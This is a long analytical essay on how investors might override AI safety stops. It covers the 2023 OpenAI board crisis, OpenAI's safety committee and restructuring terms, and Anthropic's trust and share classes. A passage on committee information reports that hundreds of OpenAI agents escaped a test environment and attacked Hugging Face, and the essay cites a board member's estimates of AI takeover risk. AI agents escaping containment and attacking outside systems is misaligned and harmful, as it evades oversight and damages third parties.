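In 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit controlled the business. It had six members: Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. A majority of directors could add or remove members, and the board answered only to itself, according to *Non-profit motives*, an article published shortly after Altman's dismissal. Four votes were therefore enough to remove Altman, and shareholders could not vote to replace the directors who cast them.

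When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that every investor and employee signed an agreement putting the company's charter, its statement of principles, ahead of their financial stake. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* reports that the operating agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". When OpenAI argued for a new structure in December 2024, it said the existing one did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission.

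Unnamed sources cited by Tong, Hu and Godoy in *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* said Microsoft owned 49% of the operating company. Microsoft had no board seat, but its 2019 investment gave it the right to approve "Major Decisions", including mergers, payments to partners and changes to the company's structure, according to an internal OpenAI memo. Those rights later gave Microsoft a veto over OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, but GeekWire's examples of such decisions do not include choosing the chief executive.

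The venture capital firms had even less power. Most had invested in April 2023, at a $29 billion valuation, through a *tender offer*, an offer to buy shares from existing holders. *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) reports that the deal gave them a share of future profits but no control.

### From the dismissal to the return

On the night of Thursday 16 November, the four directors other than Altman and Brockman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that they were about to dismiss Altman and wanted her to replace him temporarily. They had voted 4–0, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). At noon Pacific time on Friday, they told Altman he was dismissed and published a statement saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had learned of the decision from Murati 10 to 15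 minutes before Altman did. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned as OpenAI's president that day.

Anonymous sources told Forbes that by Saturday a group of investors was planning to work with Microsoft to threaten lawsuits and withhold computing resources (Oreskovic, 2023, *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*). The Verge reported that the board had agreed in principle to step down, but then hesitated and missed a 5pm deadline for averting mass resignations. That evening Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Smith had the papers ready to set up a subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

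In an October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. He opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

On Sunday Murati and other executives pressed the board to reinstate Altman. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Just before midnight Nadella announced that Microsoft was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI laboratory.

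By Monday nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Nadella publicly signalled that Microsoft would play a bigger part in OpenAI's governance (Jones, 2023, *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*).

On Tuesday 21 November Altman negotiated a new board while discussing candidates by text with Nadella, Smith and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. The court first released these messages with the names blacked out. According to GeekWire, the versions introduced at the trial in May 2026 show that Scott's "strong strong no" was about Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella objected to both Greene and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, and testified that he did so because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

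Altman then proposed a board of three: D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Smith called Summers "too risky". Altman replied that he would accept Summers and asked, "can you guys live with it?" OpenAI announced that board and Altman's return the same night. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

According to some early reports, a Microsoft representative would join the new board. But a week later, the press reported that neither Microsoft nor any other investor would get a seat (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals*). Microsoft did receive a non-voting observer's place, which it gave up in July 2024.

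### What put pressure on the directors

The evidence is strongest for the staff revolt. Sutskever testified in his deposition that executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. As he remembered it, Toner answered that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed. He told the jury in May 2026 that he had voted to reinstate Altman because he feared the instability would destroy the company, and called the vote "a Hail Mary", Piedmont Exedra reported. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal.

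Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat much easier to carry out. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing the OpenAI team at roughly $25 billion, including compensation for unvested shares. That is more than $30 million per employee on average. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued much of their work there. But the revolt began before the offer. Scott wrote in an email that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign.

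Nadella testified that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing it to competitors would have been worse. He wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk's xAI, or from starting their own company, according to Courthouse News. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the stakes of OpenAI's other investors could have become worthless. Both Microsoft and the venture firms wanted Altman back at OpenAI, but only Microsoft had a tolerable alternative.

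Many employees had money at stake too. A second tender offer, for employees' shares, was under way at a valuation of $86 billion, about three times the April valuation. Mathews reported that the sale would probably collapse without Altman. As shareholders, employees therefore had a large and immediate reason to want him back, and unlike the venture firms, they could stop the company from working.

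It is harder to show that the sale caused people to sign the letter. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity.

The evidence is weaker for a threat to cut off computing or money. The Forbes report about computing relied on anonymous sources and described a plan, so it does not show that anyone made the threat to the board. The messages and testimony from the lawsuit, as GeekWire describes them, concern hiring and board candidates. Unnamed sources told other news outlets at the time that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion Microsoft had promised in January 2023. Whether Microsoft could lawfully have withheld the rest depends on the payment terms.

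The directors knew that OpenAI ran on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft did not need to make an explicit threat. That weekend, Kahn (2023) argued in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* that Nadella held the "trump cards" despite having no board seat. But restricting OpenAI's access to the servers would also have hurt Microsoft, which had built OpenAI's models into its own products. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that the partnership had meant "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI".

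The threat to sue was probably the least important form of pressure. Two people with direct knowledge told Mathews that venture firms were exploring a case against the directors, but the crisis ended the next day. Paul Weitzel, a law professor, told Tong and colleagues that investors would have had a "weak case", since boards have broad freedom to make business decisions, even ones that turn out badly. Another law professor, Minor Myers, thought the employees had more leverage than the venture capitalists.

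### Whether the investors overrode a safety stop

OpenAI's directors had not halted a release, though some accounts treat the episode as investors defeating a board that was trying to slow down dangerous AI. Gioino, for example, mentions reports that the board dismissed Altman partly over safety concerns. The directors also had a more direct way to stop the technology. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* points out that the charter let them halt OpenAI's efforts to build artificial general intelligence, and they did not use that power.

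The new board's special committee hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, and not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of OpenAI's AI development, or its finances. WilmerHale also concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and had described their reasons accurately, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

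This review calls for some caution because OpenAI published only a summary and the committee belonged to a board that Altman had helped to choose. The texts with Microsoft show that he had proposed Taylor to handle the investigation. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but that he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

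However, evidence from before the review was commissioned supports its main finding. The day after the dismissal, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote to staff that the dismissal was not a response to the company's "safety, or security/privacy practices". On Sunday, Scott wrote to colleagues that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman "over a variety of issues" (*The fate of civilization is at stake*, Internal Tech Emails, 2026). Neither Lightcap nor Scott had taken part in the board's decision.

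By their own account, the former directors were concerned mainly about Altman's honesty, but also about safety. Sutskever had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". It also accused him of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", according to Piedmont Exedra. In a video deposition played to the jury, McCauley listed the board's concerns as lies, resistance to oversight and worries raised by senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The directors' complaints included what Altman had told colleagues about a model's safety approval.

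These accounts are compatible with WilmerHale's finding. McCauley believed that OpenAI's structure could resist investors, but only if its leaders kept the board informed. If a board cannot trust its chief executive's reports, it may not learn that a model is dangerous until after launch. The directors therefore seem to have been protecting their ability to oversee safety rather than trying to stop a particular model. Their defeat did not reverse a decision to block a release on safety grounds, but it weakened the people who might have made such a decision later.

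### How investors without votes can change a board

The directors could lawfully have kept refusing to bring Altman back, so investors did not compel his return. Even after Sutskever changed his mind, the other three directors could have outvoted him. Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views on candidates, and that the board could have ignored his views. The pressure still had much the same result as a shareholder vote to remove the directors.

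Tarn's investor Calder needed 51% of the votes to replace Tarn's board. At OpenAI, Microsoft needed no votes, because the directors came to believe they would soon have no company left to govern. Denying investors a vote therefore does not fully protect a mission guardian. The staff must also be willing to stay, which is less certain when a funder can afford to hire them all.

A board that halted a dangerous model might be in a stronger position than OpenAI's was, because a safety committee with a written test result could show employees and investors why it had acted. Sutskever testified that the process of removing Altman was "rushed" because the directors lacked experience. He had relied on information from Murati without checking it with the other people involved. WilmerHale found that the board had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Nadella testified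 that he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement.

If the committee halted one model, the staff would also keep their jobs, their colleagues and their chief executive, so they would have less reason to walk out together. As shareholders, they could still come to oppose a long delay, especially if it threatened a sale in which they expected to cash out. Their reaction would depend heavily on whether the researchers who knew the model best agreed with the committee.

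A funder that wins such a contest can influence how the new directors treat safety without asking them to promise anything. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested for the board had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he did not think safety was the problem, and that the board needed enough maturity "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". Campbell testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that the old board's attempt to make OpenAI safer had the opposite effect.

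Microsoft got only some of what it wanted. Summers joined the board despite Smith's objection and stayed until November 2025. But in March 2024 OpenAI appointed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested during the crisis. She had no duty to vote as Microsoft wished, and could have supported a safety stop that hurt its investment.

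## OpenAI's safety committee and its right to halt a release

OpenAI's new board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, six months after the crisis. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, had left that month. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its members were Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was therefore helping to review his own company's safety decisions.

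In September 2024 the board gave the committee authority to delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with any safety concerns. The board set out the committee's powers in a resolution dated 15 September, which OpenAI has not published. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general.

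OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have left the non-profit with only charitable work, so the committee might have lost its influence over the business. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, secured 20 concessions from OpenAI, which needed to know that they would not oppose its restructuring in court. OpenAI accepted California's terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October. Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Delaware's main conditions, which closely match California's.

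Under these terms, the OpenAI Foundation controls safety and security decisions and chooses the company's directors, but has little other say over the business.

### Four protections in the restructuring agreements

#### The foundation chooses the directors

The foundation owns Class N shares, a special class of shares in the commercial company. As long as it holds them, its board alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to issue more Class N shares, change its stated mission or, with some exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors. An investor therefore cannot gain the right to choose the company's directors just by buying a large stake.

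Investors have a limited power to remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the corporate charter lets shareholders dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote, the foundation's 26% stake gives it 26% of the votes, so investors would need about 90% of the rest to remove a director it supported. Even with that many votes, they could remove at most three of the nine directors in a year, and the foundation would choose the replacements.

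Even a successful vote would not lift a safety stop. The committee belongs to the foundation, so a director who lost a seat on the company's board could stay on the committee. Investors have no vote on the foundation's board.

The foundation could enforce its appointment rights in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which has a fast procedure for disputes over who validly sits on a board. California's attorney general could enforce the memorandum in the San Francisco Superior Court. An investor's best chance of gaining control would be to persuade the foundation's board to give up its Class N shares. The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. That leaves time for a lawsuit, but the memorandum gives the attorney general no veto.

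#### Directors may consider only the mission

When a decision concerns safety or security, OpenAI's charter requires the directors to consider only the company's mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests, which a PBC's directors normally have to balance against other interests. Not For Private Gain calls this the most important of the 20 concessions. The rule is in the charter article that states the mission, so the company cannot amend it without the foundation's approval.

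An investor who sued over a delayed launch could not win by showing that the directors had ignored its returns, because the charter required them to ignore those returns when deciding safety and security issues. The investor would have to argue that the delay had nothing to do with safety or security. This would be difficult if the committee had imposed the delay, since the rule expressly covers everything the committee's members decide in that role. Even if the argument succeeded, the investor would still face the deferential test that applies to a PBC's ordinary decisions.

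The rule restricts the directors' reasons, which are hard to check. It forbids a director from voting for a launch because a shareholder would profit from it. But the director could argue that OpenAI will fail without more revenue, and that a failed company cannot carry out its mission. Sutskever voted to reinstate Altman in 2023 out of a similar fear. The memorandum does not settle whether the director's argument counts as one about the mission or a forbidden one about money. Not For Private Gain calls for the attorneys general to require the committee to record its reasons in writing at the time of each important decision.

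People also disagree about how much the mission protects safety. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, quoted by Fortune (2026), thinks changes to OpenAI's mission statement and structure put profits ahead of safe products. The current short version of the mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, does not contain the word "safely". However, the Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of the technology. A court asked to enforce the rule could consider that description.

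As a shareholder, the foundation could sue directors who broke the rule. If it failed to act, the attorneys general could sue the foundation's own directors for breaching their duties to the mission. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. Members of the public cannot enforce the memorandum themselves.

#### The company needs the committee's approval

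The foundation and the company are separate corporations, so a decision by the foundation's committee does not automatically bind the company. The memorandum therefore requires a contract between them that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. California's attorney general must receive the contract and any material amendments.

If the company launched a model without approval, the foundation could sue for breach of contract and ask a judge to halt the release. It would have a strong case that damages were inadequate, because money could not undo an attack carried out with the model.

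An investor is not a party to this contract and cannot cancel it. The investor might argue that the contract unlawfully takes decisions away from the company's board, as the pension fund argued against Moelis. But section 122(18), the amendment that helps investors gain control over a board's decisions, now allows such agreements with a shareholder. The foundation is a shareholder, so the amendment also helps it protect a safety stop.

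The approval right does not cancel OpenAI's other contracts, so an investor with a promised launch date could still claim damages.

#### The committee can halt a model that has passed its tests

The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". An investor or manager therefore cannot overturn a halt by showing that the model met the company's own standards. If the company weakened those standards before a launch, the committee could still halt the release.

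The same people can enforce this power and the approval right. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that both attorneys general agreed not to object only if OpenAI meets the conditions, and reserved the right to go to court. Neither OpenAI nor California can end the memorandum alone.

The foundation's board has more freedom. It can change the committee's authority but must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change. It can change the committee's membership because the memorandum restricts only the choice of chair, who must sit on the foundation's board but not the company's. Shareholders cannot force either change. They would have to persuade or pressure the foundation's directors, as Microsoft and OpenAI's staff pressured an earlier board in 2023.

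### How the committee fits into the release decision

The Preparedness Framework leaves the release decision to the chief executive or a delegate, but the committee can block a model that either has approved. The memorandum does not give the committee the power to launch a model that the chief executive wants to withhold, so an investor would gain little by persuading the committee alone.

Suppose a new model stays below the framework's "High" threshold in tests. The advisory group recommends release and the chief executive agrees. The committee finds that the testers had too little time and requires another month of testing. An investor's $5 billion tranche will lapse in two weeks.

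The company's directors are not allowed to count the loss to shareholders as a reason to release the model. If the chief executive launched it anyway, the company would breach its contract with the foundation. The foundation could ask a court to stop the release, and could replace the company's directors with others who would dismiss the chief executive. The investor could lawfully keep its $5 billion, but could not force the committee to allow the release.

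It is less clear what happens if the committee does nothing. An approval right suggests that every launch must wait for the committee's consent, while a power to require safety measures suggests that a launch can go ahead unless the committee intervenes. The difference matters when the committee is short of time or has not received the test results. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models. Kolter has also referred in court to a "final review", which suggests that OpenAI does not launch major models until the committee has examined them.

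OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, six months before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework mentions neither the split between the foundation and the company nor the committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year and to update it before any model reached the "Critical" level of capability.

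Astra was the first model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Not For Private Gain says that OpenAI classified Astra as Critical before publishing the safeguards such a model would need, and concludes that OpenAI was improvising.

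According to Sizov, OpenAI released Astra within days of the announcement. The committee could have demanded stricter safeguards than the framework contained, or blocked the launch. What it required is not publicly known.

### Kolter's testimony

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. In a passage quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had also delayed a model by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback when it exercised its authority.

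Kolter's testimony shows that the committee has done more than approve management's proposals. He spoke under oath, though as the committee's chair he had a reason to present it as effective. The requests for information may matter as much as the formal delays. The committee can slow a launch by making the company wait for an answer, without accusing anyone of being unsafe, and outsiders may never learn of the delay.

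But the quoted testimony doesn't include the names of the models, the length of the delays or the reasons for them. Waiting three days for a missing test result would do OpenAI little harm, whereas a three-month halt could lose it a funding round. Management may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee has not yet asked for an expensive delay. Kolter's account also doesn't show whether any investor knew about the delays or had money depending on the launch dates.

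His testimony weakens some broad criticisms of OpenAI. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, an advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Two formal delays are at least some evidence that it has. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) argues that leading AI companies ultimately resolve every conflict in favor of their financial interests, whatever their legal structure. That claim is hard to reconcile with delays that management accepted, or with OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Lévesque could reply that a short delay may also be in the company's financial interest, since a dangerous launch would damage it.

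### Whether the committee is independent enough

#### Directors who sit on both boards

Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If the company ignored a halt, most of the people deciding whether the foundation should sue would also be directors of the company. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that the foundation's directors largely defer to Altman.

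OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success aligned. The overlap also makes it harder to keep directors uninformed, because they attend the company's meetings. Kolter, who has no vote on the company's board, gets some of the same benefit because he can attend all meetings of the board and its committees and must receive the information that its directors receive. The memorandum also requires directors with two roles to take annual training on their separate duties, although the company's compliance chief helps to provide it.

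The overlap makes the committee more dependent on OpenAI's management than on its investors. Not For Private Gain observes that if most of the foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, their power over appointments would still protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. A funder who wanted a faster launch would therefore do better to persuade Altman and the directors who trust him than to organize a shareholder vote.

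In September 2026, Not For Private Gain said that six of the foundation's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, both appointed in July, lead financial companies that are OpenAI customers. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Customers might want a new model early, but a dangerous one would also harm them. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, and lets the company's board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's judgment.

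The foundation has a financial interest too. Its stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, and it will receive more shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this reward could bias the committee towards speed. The effect on any single launch is probably small, because a delay of a few months matters little over 15 years, and a disaster could cost the foundation far more than a delay would.

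#### Paul Christiano's appointment

The memorandum gave the foundation until late October 2026 to have a second director who did not sit on the company's board. On 9 September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the safety committee. While at OpenAI, Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots. He left in 2021 and founded a research centre that studies whether AI models could threaten the people who build them.

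Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His subjective estimates of that risk were 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He also wrote that developers could improve safety by slowing down when necessary. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that in November Christiano raised his one-year estimate of the risk of an AI takeover to about 10% and said of AI laboratories' work on better algorithms that "they should stop that right now".

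An investor would struggle to present Christiano as a director who will approve any launch. His appointment also partly answers the criticism that the foundation's directors lack safety expertise. But he has only one vote. D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone, who were on the committee in 2024, all sit on both boards, so directors on both boards would still outnumber Kolter and Christiano if the rest of the committee has not changed. The campaign website *OpenAI Report Card* argues that the foundation did the minimum the agreement required, during an uproar over safety.

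#### Staff and information

The committee's members are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. In its September review, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to this oversight. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking, and had no chief executive when the review appeared. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

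Taylor's answer partly addresses the criticism, since the committee can use the company's staff. The company must provide the people and resources that the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides if they disagree, so the committee could get more help if that board asked for it. But the company's employees ultimately report to the chief executive whose decisions the committee reviews. There is also a dispute about how many of them still assess risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that the Financial Times described the team that assessed catastrophic risks as disbanded in July 2026, while OpenAI says the team remains.

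An incident that month showed why the committee needs good information. Hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. Its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in late June but advised that there was no need to stop it. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. It rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that safety decisions must consider only the mission. The rating does not establish that OpenAI broke the rule, because staff can misjudge a danger without putting profit first.

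OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. California's attorney general, who can enforce the memorandum, has also opened an investigation, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

#### Secret terms and undefined words

OpenAI has published neither the 2024 resolution on the committee's powers nor the contract that contains the approval right. The memorandum ties that right to OpenAI's "current practice" before the restructuring, and outsiders cannot check what that practice was. The contract might contain a loophole, such as a time limit after which the committee's silence counts as consent. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond when asked for details of how it would preserve the foundation's independence. The attorney general has a copy of the contract, which makes a hidden loophole less likely, but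 only if his office reads it critically.

The public documents also do not define "safety and security". The phrase clearly covers a model that helps attackers break into computers, but it is less clear whether it covers a chatbot that makes lonely users dependent on it, or a contract to supply the Pentagon. The memorandum refers to both "model development and deployment", which suggests that the committee can oversee training and internal tests as well as launches. A manager who wanted to avoid the committee could still argue that a decision was purely commercial.

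OpenAI could answer some of these questions in its first annual report on its mission. The memorandum requires a public report at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain completed its September review. The group wants the report to cover when the committee has halted or delayed a model, what staff the committee has, and how OpenAI interprets "safety and security".

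### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be publicly traded in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's Class N powers and the committee's contract will survive the listing.

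No term in the memorandum ends these protections when the company goes public. The foundation's control depends on its Class N shares, and the agreement with California continues until both sides end it in writing. Going public could even make the committee's rights clearer, because OpenAI would probably have to disclose the approval right, although it might redact some terms.

However, selling new shares would reduce the foundation's percentage stake, gradually making it easier for investors to remove directors. Not For Private Gain calculates that a funding round in March 2026 may already have reduced the stake to 22.3%. Investors would then need about 86% of the votes outside the foundation to reach two thirds of all votes, down from 90%. If the stake fell to 15%, they would need about 78%. They could still remove only a third of the board in a year and could not choose the replacements.

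Investors would have more influence before the listing, while OpenAI still needed them to buy shares. Large investors could refuse to buy unless the foundation gave up some of its rights, as SoftBank made part of its investment depend on a new corporate structure. The foundation could refuse, and OpenAI might then have to accept a lower share price or postpone the sale. If the foundation agreed to materially reduce its Class N rights, it would first have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice.

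## Anthropic's trust, its founders' votes and the case for an investor override

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023 to guard its mission. The trust elects most of the company's directors, and those directors supervise the managers who release models. The trust therefore works through the board, unlike OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt a model directly.

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its founders gained a separate power to outvote all the other shareholders together. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion voting shares in the offering at $83 each.

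### What each class of share can do

Anthropic's registration statement, filed on 26 October 2026, divides the company's stock into five classes. The final prospectus has the same five classes, according to Vonk's *Anthropic goes public* (2026) and Zinner.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, employees and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
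| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The LTBT | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

General matters include electing the three directors whom the trust does not choose, and the founders' company can decide those elections alone. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they generally could not affect the outcome of a vote, "regardless of how they vote".

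The founders' company votes as a majority of its seven members wish, so any four of them control its vote, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. The seven include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair. Both therefore help choose three of the directors who supervise them.

The founders' voting power doesn't depend on how many ordinary shares they own, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that issuing new stock cannot dilute it. The founders have much more at stake financially than the trustees. Each owned about 240 million Class A shares before the listing, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of that equity.

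Anthropic's largest outside funders have no general votes. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, all of it Class N. Nvidia, Microsoft and the other companies that bought shares in the private sale also received Class N. Class N shares generally become Class A if the owner sells them to an unrelated buyer. An investment fund that bought Amazon's whole stake would therefore get votes, but only as part of the 49.9% that all Class A holders share.

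### Who could reverse a refusal to release

If Dario Amodei refused to release a finished model because of a worrying test result, and investors wanted it on sale, the board could overrule or dismiss him. Either would take four votes if all seven directors voted.

Investors cannot get those four votes by replacing directors. The trust elects four directors and the founders can elect the other three. Under Delaware law, only the trust can remove the directors it elects without cause. The founders' majority might be enough to remove one of them for serious misconduct, but the trust would fill the vacancy, and a disagreement over safety would not qualify as serious misconduct.

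The founders could lose control of the other three seats if they disagreed. When no majority of them agrees on how to vote, their votes follow the split among Class A holders. If 60% of the Class A votes went to an investor's candidate, 60% of the founders' votes would too, and the candidate would win. A deadlock becomes more likely once a founder leaves, because six people can tie on a yes-or-no question, while seven can tie only if someone abstains. Even if the founders deadlocked, investors would choose only three directors, one short of a majority.

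If the founders want to release the model and the four directors elected by the trust refuse, the founders lose the vote 4–3, even if they replace the other three directors. They would have to persuade the trust to replace at least one of those four, or overrule the trust.

The trust's majority is less secure than the number of seats suggests. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as it stood in early October. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was empty. The other directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors with preferred shares had elected. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie, so Dario Amodei would have decided if the trust's three directors had voted against a launch and the other three for it.

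Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. If that approval were withheld during a dispute, the trust might be unable to fill the seat that gives it a majority. If the listing left the tie-break in place, an empty seat would help the chief executive, whether they wanted to launch or wait.

### What the trust can do about a particular release

Accounts of the trust's powers differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, according to the registration statement, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. Both accounts can be right, because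 the trustees can change who makes the company's decisions and have a direct say in a few of them.

#### Notice and advice

When Anthropic created the trust, it agreed to notify the trustees of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. That wording fits a merger better than a model launch. Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), addressed launches more directly. Before deploying a model that needed stronger safeguards, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the trust. The trustees could object, but an objection did not block the launch.

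#### Approval under the current policy

Under the RSP that took effect in February 2026, the trust can block a risk report only if the report relies partly on marginal risk. For example, Anthropic might find that a model helps attackers break into computers, but argue that it adds little danger because a competitor already sells something similar. If the trustees rejected that report, relying on the argument would violate Anthropic's policy. The trust can also request an external review of risk reports, according to *The Filing* (thesythesis.ai).

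If Anthropic concluded that the model's total risk was low, it would not need the trust's approval, and the policy would leave the release to management unless the board intervened. An executive under pressure from a funder would therefore have a reason to argue that the safeguards work, rather than that competitors are just as dangerous. The trustees could ask outside experts to check that claim, but a critical review would not itself stop the release.

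It is also unclear who could enforce the trust's approval right, because SB 53 does not penalize breaches of a separate voluntary policy. The trust's own remedy would be to replace directors who ignored that right.

#### Replacing directors

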